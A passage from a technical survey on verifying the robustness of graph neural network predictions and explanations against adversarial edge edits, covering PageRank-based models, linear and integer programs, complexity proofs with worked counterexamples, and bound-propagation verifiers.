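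These results also rule out a useful approximation of the worst-case margin. Suppose that, whenever a successful attack exists, an algorithm finds an attack that pushes the margin at least a hundredth as far below zero as the best attack does. That attack would also succeed, so the algorithm would decide exactly whether a successful attack exists.

Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Target PageRank*, encountered the same obstacle in a related problem. Deciding whether exactly B new edges, placed anywhere in the graph, can give certain nodes prescribed PageRank scores is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest achievable distance from those scores within any constant factor, because when that distance is zero, the algorithm would have to find a perfect match.

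### A linear program for the total budget

Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore use a one-sided test that runs in polynomial time. It starts from a decision process similar to that of Csáji and colleagues, with one extra node for every fragile edge.

Let d_i now be the number of fixed and fragile edges that leave node i, whether or not the fragile ones are currently in the graph. The walker at i picks one of these d_i edges at random. As before, the extra node of a fragile edge (i, j) sends the walker on to j if the edge is "on", here with probability α, and back to i if it is "off". On returning, the walker would earn the reward r_i a second time, so the extra node has reward −r_i to cancel it.

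A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and there are polynomial-time algorithms for solving one. Here its variables are rates of visits. The rate at node i, including returns from edges that are off, is x_i. (In policy iteration, x_i stood for the value of a node.) The rates at the extra node of (i, j) are $x^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}$ and $x^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}$. They satisfy

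$$x^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij} + x^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij} = \frac{x_i}{d_i},$$

$$x_v = (1-\alpha)z_v + \alpha\!\!\sum_{(i,v)\ \text{fixed}}\!\frac{x_i}{d_i} + \alpha\!\!\sum_{(i,v)\in F}\! x^{\mathrm{on}}_{iv} + \!\sum_{(v,j)\in F}\! x^{\mathrm{off}}_{vj},$$

where z_v is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. The program maximises the total reward,

$$\sum_v x_v r_v - \sum_{(i,j)\in F} x^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}\, r_i.$$

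Let e_ij be the rate that corresponds to an edit of (i, j). This is the "off" rate if the edge was in the original graph and the "on" rate if it was missing. Every edited edge at i has the same rate, x_i/d_i. The per-node budget b_i can therefore be written as a linear constraint:

$$\sum_j e_{ij} \le b_i\,\frac{x_i}{d_i}.$$

This doesn't work for the total budget. Each edit uses one unit of the budget, but its rate measures how often the walker passes it, so an edit at a busy node has a higher rate than one at a remote node. Dividing each rate by x_i/d_i would give a correct count, but x_i is a variable, so the constraint would no longer be linear.

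Bojchevski and Günnemann first solve this exactly with counters. Each fragile edge gets two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to one, $\beta^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}$ and $\beta^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}$, with the conditions

$$x^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij}\,\beta^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij} = 0, \qquad x^{\mathrm{off}}_{ij}\,\beta^{\mathrm{on}}_{ij} = 0.$$

If the edge is on and the walker can reach it, the first condition forces β^off to 0 and so β^on to 1. The counters of all edited edges then add up to the number of edits. The resulting program is equivalent to the original problem, but it is non-convex because it contains products of variables. The hardness result also applies to it.

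Their second step replaces all of these conditions with a single linear constraint. Given a fixed upper bound $\bar x_i$ on each x_i, it requires

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in F} \frac{d_i}{\bar x_i}\, e_{ij} \le \Delta.$$

A real edit at i adds $x_i/\bar x_i$, which is at most 1, to the left-hand side. Every attack within the total budget therefore satisfies the constraint, but some attacks that exceed the budget may satisfy it too. The program's maximum is thus at least the adversary's true maximum, so the negative of the program's maximum is a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If this bound is positive for every rival class, the node is robust.

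The relaxed program keeps the per-node budgets exactly, so its bound is never worse than the margin policy iteration finds when it ignores the total budget.

### Where the upper bounds come from

The quality of the test depends on the bounds $\bar x_v$. If they are too high, edits count very little toward the total budget, which then has hardly any effect. Bounds that are too low can make the constraint exclude a legal attack, so a "robust" answer may be wrong.

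Bojchevski and Günnemann suggest running policy iteration once for each node v, with a reward of 1 at v and 0 elsewhere, the same F and the same per-node budgets. With per-node budgets alone, one run for v covers every target. They state that this maximises x_v. However, it actually maximises the PageRank $\pi_t(v)$, which is smaller than x_v whenever some of v's fragile edges are off. With k_v such edges, their own Proposition 2 gives

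$$x_v = \frac{d_v}{d_v - k_v}\,\pi_t(v).$$

An example constructed for this report shows that the difference matters. Node t has a fixed edge to node a and a fragile edge to node b, both initially present. Nodes a and b each have a single edge back to t. With α = 0.5 and rewards of −0.3 at t, 1 at a and −1 at b, the margin at t is 0.2. Deleting just the edge to b lowers the margin to −0.133 and flips the label.

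The highest possible PageRank of t is 2/3, but x_t is 4/3 after the deletion. If the program uses 2/3 as the upper bound, it counts this single deletion as two edits. With a total budget of one, it reports a lower bound of 0.033 and wrongly certifies t as robust.

The remedy is to multiply the maximum PageRank by d_v/f_v, where f_v is the number of fixed edges leaving v. The test requires at least one fixed edge at every node, so this factor is always defined. In the example, the upper bound becomes 4/3, and the program returns the correct margin of −0.133. If the adversary can only delete edges and b_v is smaller than d_v, the smaller factor d_v/(d_v − b_v) is also valid. The appendix gives a bound that takes less computation, d_v/f_v alone. It assumes only that no PageRank exceeds one and needs no correction, but it is usually much looser.

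Even the corrected bounds can be loose. Suppose a node has 20 outgoing edges, one fixed and 19 that may all be deleted. The factor is then 20, and deleting a single edge counts as at most 1/19 of an edit.

### What a negative bound leaves open

The three-node example with a total budget of one is robust at t, because the adversary's best single edit leaves a margin of 0.017. The corrected upper bounds are 4/3 at t and 2/3 at a. If the adversary inserts both t→b and a→b, the relaxed program counts the first edit as 0.48 and the second as 0.24. The total of 0.72 is within the budget, so the program allows both edits. It returns the margin of the graph with both edges, −0.02, and fails to certify t.

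A negative bound can therefore mean either that an attack exists or that the relaxation is too loose. Bojchevski and Günnemann suggest applying the edits from the relaxed solution and checking whether the label changes. One must also count these edits, since they may exceed the total budget, as they do here. The relaxed solution can also mix two different choices of edges at a node, so it may not correspond to a single graph. If the edits form an admissible graph and the label changes, the node is not robust. Otherwise, its robustness remains unknown.

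### The experiments of 2019

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the relaxed program on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with adversaries who could only delete edges. They used the same per-node budgets as in their policy iteration experiments and gradually raised the total budget. Since every target needs its own linear programs, they certified only 150 randomly chosen test nodes.

Adding a total budget to the per-node budgets noticeably increased the share of nodes that could be certified. On Citeseer the increase was larger when the per-node budgets were generous, which makes sense because the total budget then rules out more attacks. On random graphs in which every edge was fragile, the running time grew linearly with the number of edges.

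These shares may be too high or too low. If the experiments used the upper bounds as the main text describes them, without the factor for edges that are off, some of the certified nodes may not be robust. Nodes that the test failed to certify may still be robust.

### Unequal costs for insertions and deletions

Schuchardt and colleagues extended all the deterministic methods for graphs that existed at the time to allow unequal edit costs. Previously, those methods could only forbid a type of edit or give it the same cost as the others.

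Most of their proofs lead to Knapsack problems with local constraints. These instances have only two costs, and dynamic programming or a linear relaxation solves them efficiently. Adapting the relaxed program above means multiplying each term e_ij in the total budget constraint by the cost of that edit. A legal attack still satisfies the constraint, because every edit counts for at most its true cost.

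They also interpret these proofs in terms of graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one graph into another when node numbering doesn't matter. Computing this distance is NP-hard, but a verifier doesn't need to compute it, because renumbering a graph's nodes only renumbers the model's predictions. A proof for all edits within a budget therefore also covers every renumbered version of the edited graphs.

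### Exact answers through integer programming

If the one-sided test leaves a node undecided, an exact verifier can still decide it but may take a very long time. Such a verifier could solve a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving these programs is NP-hard in general. Olsen used one to solve Link Building for small graphs and small k, and Gupta and colleagues formulated one for their problem of matching prescribed scores.

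Their formulation avoids the difficulty with rates and counts. Let q_i be the PageRank that leaves node i along each of its outgoing edges, before the factor α, and let a binary variable b_ij be 1 if the edge (i, j) is present. The amount that leaves along (i, j) is the product y_ij = b_ij q_i. Because q_i lies between 0 and 1, three linear conditions describe this product exactly:

$$0 \le y_{ij} \le q_i, \qquad y_{ij} \le b_{ij}, \qquad y_{ij} \ge q_i - (1-b_{ij}).$$

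They force y_ij to 0 if b_ij is 0 and to q_i if b_ij is 1. Gupta and colleagues need several binary variables per pair because they allow several copies of an edge, but one is enough for π-PPNP.

Adapting this to verification is straightforward, although Gupta and colleagues don't discuss it. The number of edits is a linear function of the binary variables, so the total budget and any per-node budgets on outgoing or incoming edges are linear constraints. The margin is linear in the PageRank scores, so the program can minimise it directly, without upper bounds from policy iteration. Undirected edits only require the constraint b_ij = b_ji.

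The program has as many binary variables as there are fragile edges, so it becomes far larger if the adversary can also insert edges. Gupta and colleagues expect their own program, which has variables for every pair of nodes, to require a lot of computation on large graphs, and they use heuristics there instead. Those heuristics search for good edits but cannot prove that none exist.

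## Verifying explanations that must survive edge edits

A prediction can be robust even if its explanation is not. Suppose an analyst explains a node's label by pointing to a few nearby edges. Edits elsewhere in the graph may leave the label unchanged but create another way for the node to get it, so that those edges no longer account for the label. Qiu and colleagues define a kind of explanation that must survive such edits, and study how hard it is to check or find one. Their proof sketches have several gaps. The hardness results can largely be repaired, but the claim of a polynomial-time case cannot.

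### Three kinds of witness

Suppose the model M predicts label l for node v in the graph G. An explanation is a subgraph W of G, and G \ W is G with W's edges deleted but all its nodes kept.

- W is a **factual witness** if the model still predicts l for v when it sees only W.
- W is a **counterfactual witness** if, in addition, the model no longer predicts l on G \ W.
- W is a **k-robust counterfactual witness** if it remains a counterfactual witness for l after any k or fewer edits outside W.

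Qiu and colleagues give an example from computer security. A graph neural network labels a script called breach.sh "vulnerable" because an attacker can reach it by two paths, each through the command prompt and a different privileged file. Each path alone is a factual witness but not a counterfactual one, because deleting it leaves the other path and the script keeps its label. The two paths together form a counterfactual witness.

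Checking a factual witness takes one run of the model on W, assuming l is already known. Checking a counterfactual witness takes a second run, on G \ W. Both checks therefore take polynomial time (Lemmas 2 and 3).

For a robust witness, every graph G′ that the adversary can reach must satisfy three conditions:

$$M(v, G') = l, \qquad M(v, W) = l, \qquad M(v, G' \setminus W) \ne l.$$

Edits never change W, so one run is enough to check the condition on W for all graphs. The condition on G′ is ordinary robustness verification with W's edges excluded from the fragile edges. The condition on G′ \ W is new, and in it the adversary tries to restore the label l rather than change it.

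The single node v and the whole graph G count as trivial witnesses. Qiu and colleagues consider G robust because nothing outside it is left to edit. This reasoning holds only for deletions, since an adversary who can insert edges may still connect any pair of nonadjacent nodes.

### Checking a robust witness

Theorem 1 states that verifying a k-robust counterfactual witness is NP-hard. The proof sketch considers PageRank-based models. It treats the task that remains after a candidate witness W passes the two quick checks as a generalisation of Link Building, the NP-hard problem of maximising a node's PageRank by adding k new links.

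The sketch does not account for "yes" having opposite meanings in the two problems. In Link Building, it means that some set of links achieves the desired PageRank, which corresponds to a successful attack, while in witness verification it means that no attack succeeds. The reduction would therefore show that verification is coNP-hard and that deciding whether some edits break the witness is NP-hard.

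Verification is also in coNP, because a set of edits that breaks the witness is a short proof that the answer is "no". If it were NP-hard under the reductions used so far, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) avoids this problem in a similar result about explanations that must survive small changes to a model's weights. It proves that deciding whether an explanation is *not* robust is NP-complete.

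The sketch also skips some steps. Link Building allows new links into only one node, whereas the definition of a robust witness lets the adversary edit any pair outside W. W contains only edges of G, so it cannot prevent the adversary from adding a missing edge. The sketch does not show how a maximum PageRank translates into a label or how to construct a suitable W.

The following argument, derived here, supplies these steps when the adversary can change only a set F of fragile edges. It starts from the earlier hard instance for π-PPNP with a total budget, in which inserting k links can flip the label of a node t exactly when a graph U has an independent set of size k. We add a new target s, which has no incoming edges and one outgoing edge, to t. The features of s favour the rival class by a tiny amount ε, and W consists of the edge from s to t. By convention, a walker at a node without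 outgoing edges stays there until it jumps.

- On W alone, the walker from s can only move to t, whose own features favour the current class. The model predicts l.
- Without W, the walker never leaves s. The rival wins, whatever edits the adversary makes within F.
- On an edited graph that includes W, the margin at s is α times the margin at t, minus (1 − α)ε. If ε is small enough, both margins have the same sign.

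W is therefore a robust witness exactly when no attack on t exists, and verifying that W is a robust witness is coNP-complete for π-PPNP with a total budget and a given set F.

### Removing the witness after an edit

According to Lemma 4, a counterfactual witness for a PageRank-based model is k-robust if and only if the label stays the same under the worst k edits outside the witness. If this were true, verifying a witness would be no different from verifying a prediction.

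One direction holds because a witness is robust only if the label survives the edits. The other direction also requires that removing W changes the label after every permitted set of edits. Qiu and colleagues wrongly infer this from the fact that removing W changes the label in the original graph.

A counterexample needs only three nodes, t, p and q, with the edges t→p and p→q. Let α = 0.5. The target t's own features favour the rival class by 1, while p's features and q's features each favour the predicted class by 3. W is the edge t→p, and the adversary may make any one edit outside W.

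| Graph | Margin at t |
|---|---|
| original | 1 |
| original without W | −1 |
| after the worst single edit (inserting p→t or q→t) | 0.714 |
| with t→q inserted | 1 |
| with t→q inserted, without W | 1 |

W, the edge t→p, is a counterfactual witness in the original graph, and no single edit changes t's label, so W counts as 1-robust under Lemma 4. But if the adversary inserts t→q, t keeps its label even without W, so W is no longer a counterfactual witness.

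An exact verifier must therefore also search G \ W for edits that restore l. With two classes and per-node budgets on outgoing edges only, policy iteration can do this too, after swapping the signs of the rewards. With more classes it may not be enough, because the adversary needs a single graph in which l beats every rival. If one rival beats l in every admissible graph, W passes. But if different rivals win in different graphs, policy iteration can't determine whether W passes, since it optimizes one margin at a time.

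### Finding a robust witness

By Theorem 2, generating a k-robust counterfactual witness is coNP-hard in general. The corresponding yes-or-no question is whether there is a subgraph W that remains a counterfactual witness under every set of at most k edits outside W.

The proof sketch is meant to show that the complementary question, whether no robust witness W exists, is NP-complete. Its argument for membership in NP is to guess one subgraph and one set of edits that breaks it, which proves only that this subgraph fails. To show that no robust witness exists, one would need a successful set of edits for every subgraph, and there can be exponentially many subgraphs.

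The search for a witness W is in a class called Σ₂ᵖ because it has the form "there exists a W such that, for all permitted edits, W survives." An algorithm for a problem in this class may guess a solution, as in NP, and then call an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. Here the algorithm guesses W and uses the oracle to check whether any permitted edits break it. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either.

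*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) studies classifiers that label an input according to the k most similar examples. One kind of explanation for a label is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the label whatever the values of the other features are. With binary features and k ≥ 3, finding a sufficient reason of at most a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For k = 1, checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but finding a small one is still NP-complete.

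The other half of the sketch also makes an invalid inference, that finding a witness is hard because checking one is hard. In Theorem 1, the verifier receives a particular W, but someone looking for a witness may choose another subgraph that is easier to check.

The construction with s and t proves the theorem, again with a given set F. All its fragile edges are missing from G, so no subgraph of G can protect them. If the adversary can flip the label of s, the same attack breaks every witness. If not, the edge s→t is a non-trivial robust witness. Deciding whether such a witness exists is therefore coNP-hard. Whether it is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard remains open.

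### A total budget and a per-node budget together

Qiu and colleagues also claim that verification is tractable for PageRank-based models when the adversary can make at most k edits in total and at most b at each node, where b is a small constant. Their verifier first checks that W is a counterfactual witness. For each rival class, it then uses a version of policy iteration to look for the most harmful edit set E\*, and accepts W only if E\* leaves the label unchanged and contains at most k edits.

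Policy iteration, however, enforces only the per-node budget. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that E\* may exceed k, and that rejecting W then "may accidentally reject some legitimate cases". They consider this acceptable because their algorithm for generating witnesses only needs acceptances to be correct. But because the test sometimes rejects robust witnesses, it is one-sided and does not establish that exact verification takes polynomial time.

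The earlier example with nodes t, a and b shows such a rejection when both budgets are one. The edges t→a, a→t and b→t are present, and the adversary may insert t→b or a→b. Let W consist of t→a and a→t. To make W a counterfactual witness, we change t's own features from neutral to favouring the rival by 0.01.

| Edges inserted | Margin at t | Margin at t without W |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.327 | −0.010 |
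| a→b | 0.232 | −0.010 |
| t→b | 0.010 | −0.307 |
| both | −0.026 | −0.307 |

With a total budget of one, the adversary can't insert both edges. W passes in every graph within the budget, so it is a 1-robust counterfactual witness. But policy iteration selects both edges because they have different source nodes. The resulting set of two edits exceeds the budget, and the verifier rejects W.

The printed procedure can also let a node accumulate more than b edits over several rounds, which may cause further false rejections. This happens because Qiu and colleagues combine each round's selection with the edits from earlier rounds, cancelling any that occur twice. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead select each round's edits afresh from the original graph.

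A better implementation could fix this bug, but no polynomial-time algorithm can be exact unless P = NP. The hard instance with s and t is just as hard with a budget of one outgoing edit per node, for the reason given earlier for Link Building. Policy iteration accepts any set of fragile edges, including the one in this instance, so the claimed tractable case conflicts with this result.

The reduction fails if an edit counts at both of its endpoints and node v has a budget of one, because all the fragile edges in the hard instance end at v and the adversary could insert only one of them. Qiu and colleagues limit the edits for "each involved nodes", which suggests that an edit does count at both endpoints.

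For directed graphs, the reduction works again if each node u of U has its own relay node, with a fixed edge from the relay to v. The fragile edge then runs from u to its relay instead of directly to v, so no two fragile edges share a node. The extra step reduces the number of walkers that reach v by a factor α, and the relays add a constant to v's PageRank. Neither change affects which set of k sources is best, so only the threshold for the label has to change. Verification therefore remains coNP-complete with a per-node budget of one, regardless of which endpoints of an edge count toward the budget.

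The reduction leaves two cases open. It doesn't apply to undirected graphs, where it is natural to count each edit at both endpoints, because each undirected edge would also lead walkers back. It also needs a restricted set F, whereas the original definition lets the adversary edit any pair outside W. Policy iteration doesn't provide an exact algorithm for either case. In the example above, t→b and a→b both end at b, so with a budget of one at both endpoints, E\* would not be a permitted attack.

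### Robust, attacked or undecided

The result of policy iteration contains more information than the verifier of Qiu and colleagues uses. Suppose E\* is the worst edit set under the per-node budgets alone. There are four cases:

| Label after E\* | Size of E\* | Their verifier | What the result implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | at most k | accepts | the label is robust |
| unchanged | more than k | rejects | the label is robust |
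| changed | at most k | rejects | an attack exists |
| changed | more than k | rejects | undecided |

The rejection in the second row is unnecessary. If the label survives the worst attack under the per-node budgets, it also survives every weaker one, including all those with at most k edits, so the size of E\* matters only if the label changes.

This case arises in the three-node example if b's own features favour the rival by 0.7 instead of 0.9. Policy iteration still inserts both edges, but the margin at t stays positive at 0.014. The verifier rejects W because E\* has two edits, even though the same run shows that the label is robust.

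The same table applies to the search for edits that restore l on G \ W. With two classes, W is robust if it passes both searches, whatever the sizes of the edit sets. If either search finds an attack with at most k edits, W is not robust. Otherwise the verifier should report "undecided". The relaxed linear program for total budgets could settle some of these cases, and an integer program could in principle settle all of them.

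### The algorithm that generates witnesses

RoboGExp, an algorithm by Qiu and colleagues, generates a witness for a set of target nodes. It starts with only the targets and processes them one at a time. For each target, it searches for the edits that would lower the margin most and adds the corresponding edges to the witness, so that the adversary can no longer edit them. It then verifies the enlarged witness and returns the whole graph if verification fails.

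This strategy makes sense if the adversary mostly deletes edges. It can't protect against insertions in the same way, since a subgraph of G cannot contain an edge that G lacks.

Lemma 5 states that generating a witness for PageRank-based models takes polynomial time if both budgets apply. RoboGExp may well stop within that time, but it can return the whole graph even when a smaller robust witness exists. Deciding whether a non-trivial witness exists also remains hard when every node has a budget of one. The lemma is therefore best read as a bound on the running time of a heuristic.

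For general networks, Theorem 3 gives a running time on the order of N + |G| predictions, where |G| is the size of the graph and N is the number of edit sets the algorithm verifies. This bound is not polynomial in general, because an exact verifier may have to try every edit set within the budget, so N can grow exponentially with k.

For PageRank-based models, the stated time for verifying one target is

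$$O\big(L|G'|\,(d_m \log d_m + LF(|E| + |V|F))\big),$$

where G′ is G \ W, $d_m$ is the largest degree and F is the number of features. The factor |G′| is meant to bound the number of rounds of policy iteration. Qiu and colleagues cite Hollanders and colleagues for this bound, which, as noted earlier, is unproven in general. The sorting term is also too small if the adversary can insert edges, because each node then has about |V| candidate edges to rank.

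A parallel version, paraRoboGExp, divides the graph among several workers. Each worker looks for harmful edits in its own part, and a coordinator checks the combined result. This can speed up rejections, because an attack found by one worker is valid for the whole graph. It does little for exhaustive verification, because the coordinator would still have to check every set of edits that spans more than one part. If the fragile edges are split evenly among ten workers and the budget is ten, that includes all but about one in a billion sets of ten edits.

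### Experiments with RoboGExp

Qiu and colleagues tested their algorithms on four datasets. BAHouse is a synthetic graph with 300 nodes, PPI is a network of 2,245 interacting proteins, and CiteSeer is a citation graph with 3,327 papers. The largest dataset, Reddit, has 232,965 posts and almost 115 million edges. The adversary mainly deleted edges, with k between 4 and 20. The paper does not report a per-node budget.

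They compared RoboGExp with two methods that learn explanations without a guarantee of robustness. CF-GNNExp finds a small set of edges whose deletion changes the label. CF² looks for edges that explain the label both factually and counterfactually. The table gives the results on CiteSeer for k = 20 and 20 target nodes.

| Measure | RoboGExp | CF² | CF-GNNExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised edit distance | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
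| Fidelity+ | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity− | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Size of explanation | 66 | 132 | 78 |

The normalised edit distance measures how much a method's explanations differ before and after the graph changes, so lower values are better. Fidelity+ is the share of targets for which removing the explanation changes the label, and should be 1 for counterfactual witnesses. Fidelity− is the share of targets for which giving the model only the explanation changes the label, and should be 0 for factual witnesses.

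RoboGExp did best on all these measures, and its explanations were half the size of those from CF². But its Fidelity+ of 0.79 means that removing the explanation did not change the label for about a fifth of the targets. For those targets, the output was not a counterfactual witness even before any edits. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to cases where no non-trivial robust witness exists.

The edit distance doesn't test the guarantee in the definition, which is that a k-robust witness remains valid, without being regenerated, whatever k edits the adversary makes outside it. Testing this would require keeping each explanation fixed and looking for the worst edits against it.

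The experiments all used a three-layer GCN, so the special verifier for PageRank-based models doesn't apply to them. An exact general verifier would have to try far too many edit sets. CiteSeer has 9,104 edges, which gives about 6 × 10⁶⁰ sets of 20 deletions. Most of these edges lie too far from any given target to matter, but even 40 relevant edges give about 6 × 10¹¹ sets of up to 20 deletions. Checking them at one millisecond each would take almost 20 years. The reported explanations are therefore unlikely to have been fully verified for k = 20.

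RoboGExp took 58.6% as long as CF-GNNExp and 12.03% as long as CF², where the times for both competitors include training. On Reddit with k = 10, going from two threads to ten reduced the running time by 70.7%, a speed-up of about 3.4 compared with an ideal of five.

Two case studies illustrate the intended use. In one, the same explanation for a molecule's toxicity stayed valid for two variants, each missing one bond, while CF² gave a different explanation for each. In the other, the label of a quantum computing paper changed from "Physics" to "Computer Science" after the paper received new citations, and RoboGExp found a new explanation. Qiu and colleagues say this paper comes from CiteSeer, but neither label is among the six classes they list for that dataset.

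### Other guarantees for explanations

In later work, part of the same group avoids edits by comparing nodes in the existing graph. In *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for pairs of nodes with similar features and neighbourhoods but different predicted labels. For example, if only one of two similar loan applicants gets a loan, this may indicate unfair treatment. Searching all pairs of n nodes takes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which avoids searching exponentially many edit sets. However, finding such a pair does not guarantee anything about the predictions after the graph changes.

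An adversary can also attack the program that produces the explanations. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) claims, by reduction from Knapsack, that it is NP-hard to find the edge edits that change such a program's output most. In the proof, the value of an edit is the number of explanatory edges it changes. The proof doesn't establish NP-hardness, because these values are small whole numbers and dynamic programming solves Knapsack in polynomial time when all values are that small.

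*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee by changing the classifier and the explainer instead of verifying existing ones. Its method, XGNNCert, is mainly for classifying whole graphs. It assigns every possible edge to one of T groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that spreads the edges evenly. It then builds T versions of the graph, each combining the real edges from one group with every possible edge from several other groups, whether or not those edges exist in the original graph.

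An edit can affect only the version that contains its group of real edges, because the other versions either omit that group or already include every possible edge in it. The classifier labels each version and takes a majority vote, so each edit can move at most one vote from the leading class to another. If the vote is 50 to 20, for example, 14 edits cannot change the result. A similar vote on the importance of each edge determines the explanation.

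The guarantee is that the label stays the same and that at least λ of the explanatory edges remain in the explanation. On one synthetic dataset with five correct explanatory edges per graph, at least two remained in the explanation under an average of 6.2 arbitrary edits. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not delete explanatory edges, much as the definition of a robust witness protects W from edits.

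Computing the guarantee takes about T times as long as running the original explainer, however many edits the budget allows. But the explanations are less accurate. With T = 70 and the explainer PGExplainer, the share of correct edges fell from 0.740 to 0.725 on that synthetic dataset, and from 0.531 to 0.373 on the real dataset FC. The guarantee is also weaker than that of a robust witness. It limits how much the explanation can change, but doesn't ensure that the remaining edges would produce the label on their own or that removing them would change the label.

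Little is known about the complexity of such requirements for explanations in general. The survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) finds that computing a counterfactual explanation is already hard for most types of model. It lists the effect of requiring robustness to model changes as unknown.

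## How verifiers for message-passing networks search, and how far they get

Robustness verification for message-passing networks is coNP-complete, so exact verifiers can be expected to take exponential time on some inputs. Many nodes in real graphs are much easier to verify. Three exact verifiers exploit this, namely SCIP-MPNN by Hojny and colleagues, GNNev by Liu and colleagues, and RobLight by Lu and colleagues. Before trying particular edit sets, all three compute bounds on how much any edit set could change each number the network computes. If these bounds rule out a change of label, the node is robust. Otherwise, the verifier, or the solver it calls, splits the problem into smaller cases.

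### Bounds over an incomplete graph

Lu and colleagues work with incomplete graphs, in which each node pair is a fixed edge, a fixed non-edge or unknown. At the start, the unknown pairs are the fragile edges. Setting every unknown pair as an edge or a non-edge gives an ordinary graph, called a completion. For each node, layer and vector entry, bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds that hold in all completions.

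In layer 0 both values equal the node's feature, which edits can't change. In each later layer, the verifier works out how low and how high the aggregate could be:

- **Sum:** the highest value adds up all the fixed neighbours and those unknown neighbours whose contribution is positive. The lowest value includes only the unknown neighbours with a negative contribution.
- **Max:** the highest value is the largest among all fixed and unknown neighbours. The lowest is the largest among the fixed neighbours alone, because the other edges may all be absent. If there are no fixed neighbours, the node may have none at all, so the value 0 also counts.
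- **Mean:** the verifier sorts the unknown neighbours, adds them to the fixed ones one at a time, starting with the largest, and keeps the highest mean it sees. For the lowest mean it starts with the smallest.

For example, suppose a node has one fixed neighbour with the value 2 and two unknown neighbours with the values 5 and −1.

| Aggregation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| sum | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
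| max | 2 | 5 |
| mean | (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 | (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 |

From the second layer on, each neighbour's value is an interval, so the verifier computes the lowest aggregate from the lower bounds and the highest from the upper bounds. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two bounds. The verifier then applies the ReLU to each bound separately.

Each weight is either positive or negative, so it enters each bound once. Computing both bounds therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two predictions on a graph that contains all the fixed and unknown edges. Such a graph can have |V|² edges, so Lu and colleagues give a time of O(L|V|²) for sum and max aggregation. For mean aggregation, sorting raises this to O(L|V|² log |V|). Both formulas treat vector lengths as constants. If the adversary can only delete edges, the number of edges replaces |V|².

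Let c be the predicted class of the target. The node is robust if

$$\text{lowest score of } c \;\ge\; \text{highest score of } c' \quad \text{for every rival } c'.$$

In any completion, the score of c is at least the left-hand side and the score of c′ is at most the right-hand side, so no rival can overtake c. This counts a tie as no change, as Lu and colleagues do. Their paper prints the condition in reverse, requiring the highest score of c to be below the lowest score of every rival. Read literally, that would certify exactly those nodes whose label is sure to change. The printed lower bound for the mean also has a maximum where there should be a minimum.

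### Why the bounds can miss a robust node

The test can fail on the Subset Sum network from the hardness proof. In the earlier robust instance, the features are 3, 5, 8 and 12 and the target sum is 14. The rival wins only if s, the sum of the chosen features minus 14, is zero, but no subset of these features sums to 14.

Bound propagation finds only that s lies between −14 and 14. Both hidden numbers, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), then lie between 0 and 14. The bounds therefore allow the rival's score, ReLU(1 − |s|), to be anything from 0 to 1. The current class scores ½, which is below the rival's upper bound of 1, so the test is inconclusive. The interval for s includes 0, although no completion produces that value.

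Intervals also don't record which numbers depend on the same edge. Suppose a node may or may not have an edge to a neighbour with the vector (1, 1), and the next weights subtract the second entry from the first. The result is 0 with or without the edge. But if the verifier bounds the aggregated entries before applying the weights, it gets an interval from 0 to 1 for each entry, and therefore an interval from −1 to 1 for their difference.

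RobLight avoids part of this loss by multiplying each neighbour's vector by the weights before aggregating. In the example, the neighbour's contribution is then 1 − 1 = 0 from the start. This reordering is valid for sum and mean but not for max, which is one reason max networks are the hardest for RobLight.

### Bounds that take the budget into account

The intervals so far allow any number of edits, but they can be much narrower with a small edit budget. Hojny and colleagues give the example of a node with three neighbours, whose values lie in [1, 2], [2, 3] and [3, 4]. Three other nodes, with values in [−4, −3], [−3, −2] and [−2, −1], could become neighbours. All weights are 1.

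If the adversary can make any edits, the sum lies between −9 and 9. With a budget of three edits, the highest sum is still 9, but the lowest rises to −4, which the adversary reaches by deleting the neighbour in [3, 4] and inserting the two nodes with the lowest values. To find the worst edits, the verifier ranks them by their effect on the bound, as it would for a single linear layer.

However, this calculation treats each node separately. With a total budget of one, each node's interval allows for one edit at that node, so the next layer combines edits that no single attack could make together. Liu and colleagues measured the average width of the intervals in three-layer networks with sum aggregation when the adversary could delete one edge.

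| Dataset | Budget used in the bounds | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | yes | 0.58 | 7.46 | 91.94 |
| Cora | no | 0.67 | 9.29 | 104.66 |
| Yelp | yes | 1.80 | 28.76 | 711.55 |
| Yelp | no | 11.16 | 391.38 | 7,880.43 |

On Cora, the intervals become about twelve times as wide with each layer, and accounting for the budget barely slows this growth. It helps far more on Yelp, a fraud detection dataset. Either way, bounds alone become less useful as networks get deeper.

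One of Liu and colleagues' lower bounds for max aggregation is too high as printed. Suppose a node has a fixed neighbour with the value 1 and a fragile edge to a neighbour with the value 5, and the adversary can make one edit, either deleting that edge or inserting an edge to a node with the value 6. The formula gives a lower bound of 5, but deleting the fragile edge leaves a maximum of 1. If the software uses this formula, it could certify a node that isn't robust.

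### Splitting on unknown edges

RobLight turns the one-sided test into an exact verifier by splitting the problem. In each case it does the following:

1. Compute the prediction on the graph in which every unknown pair keeps its original state. If the label has changed, this graph is a successful attack.
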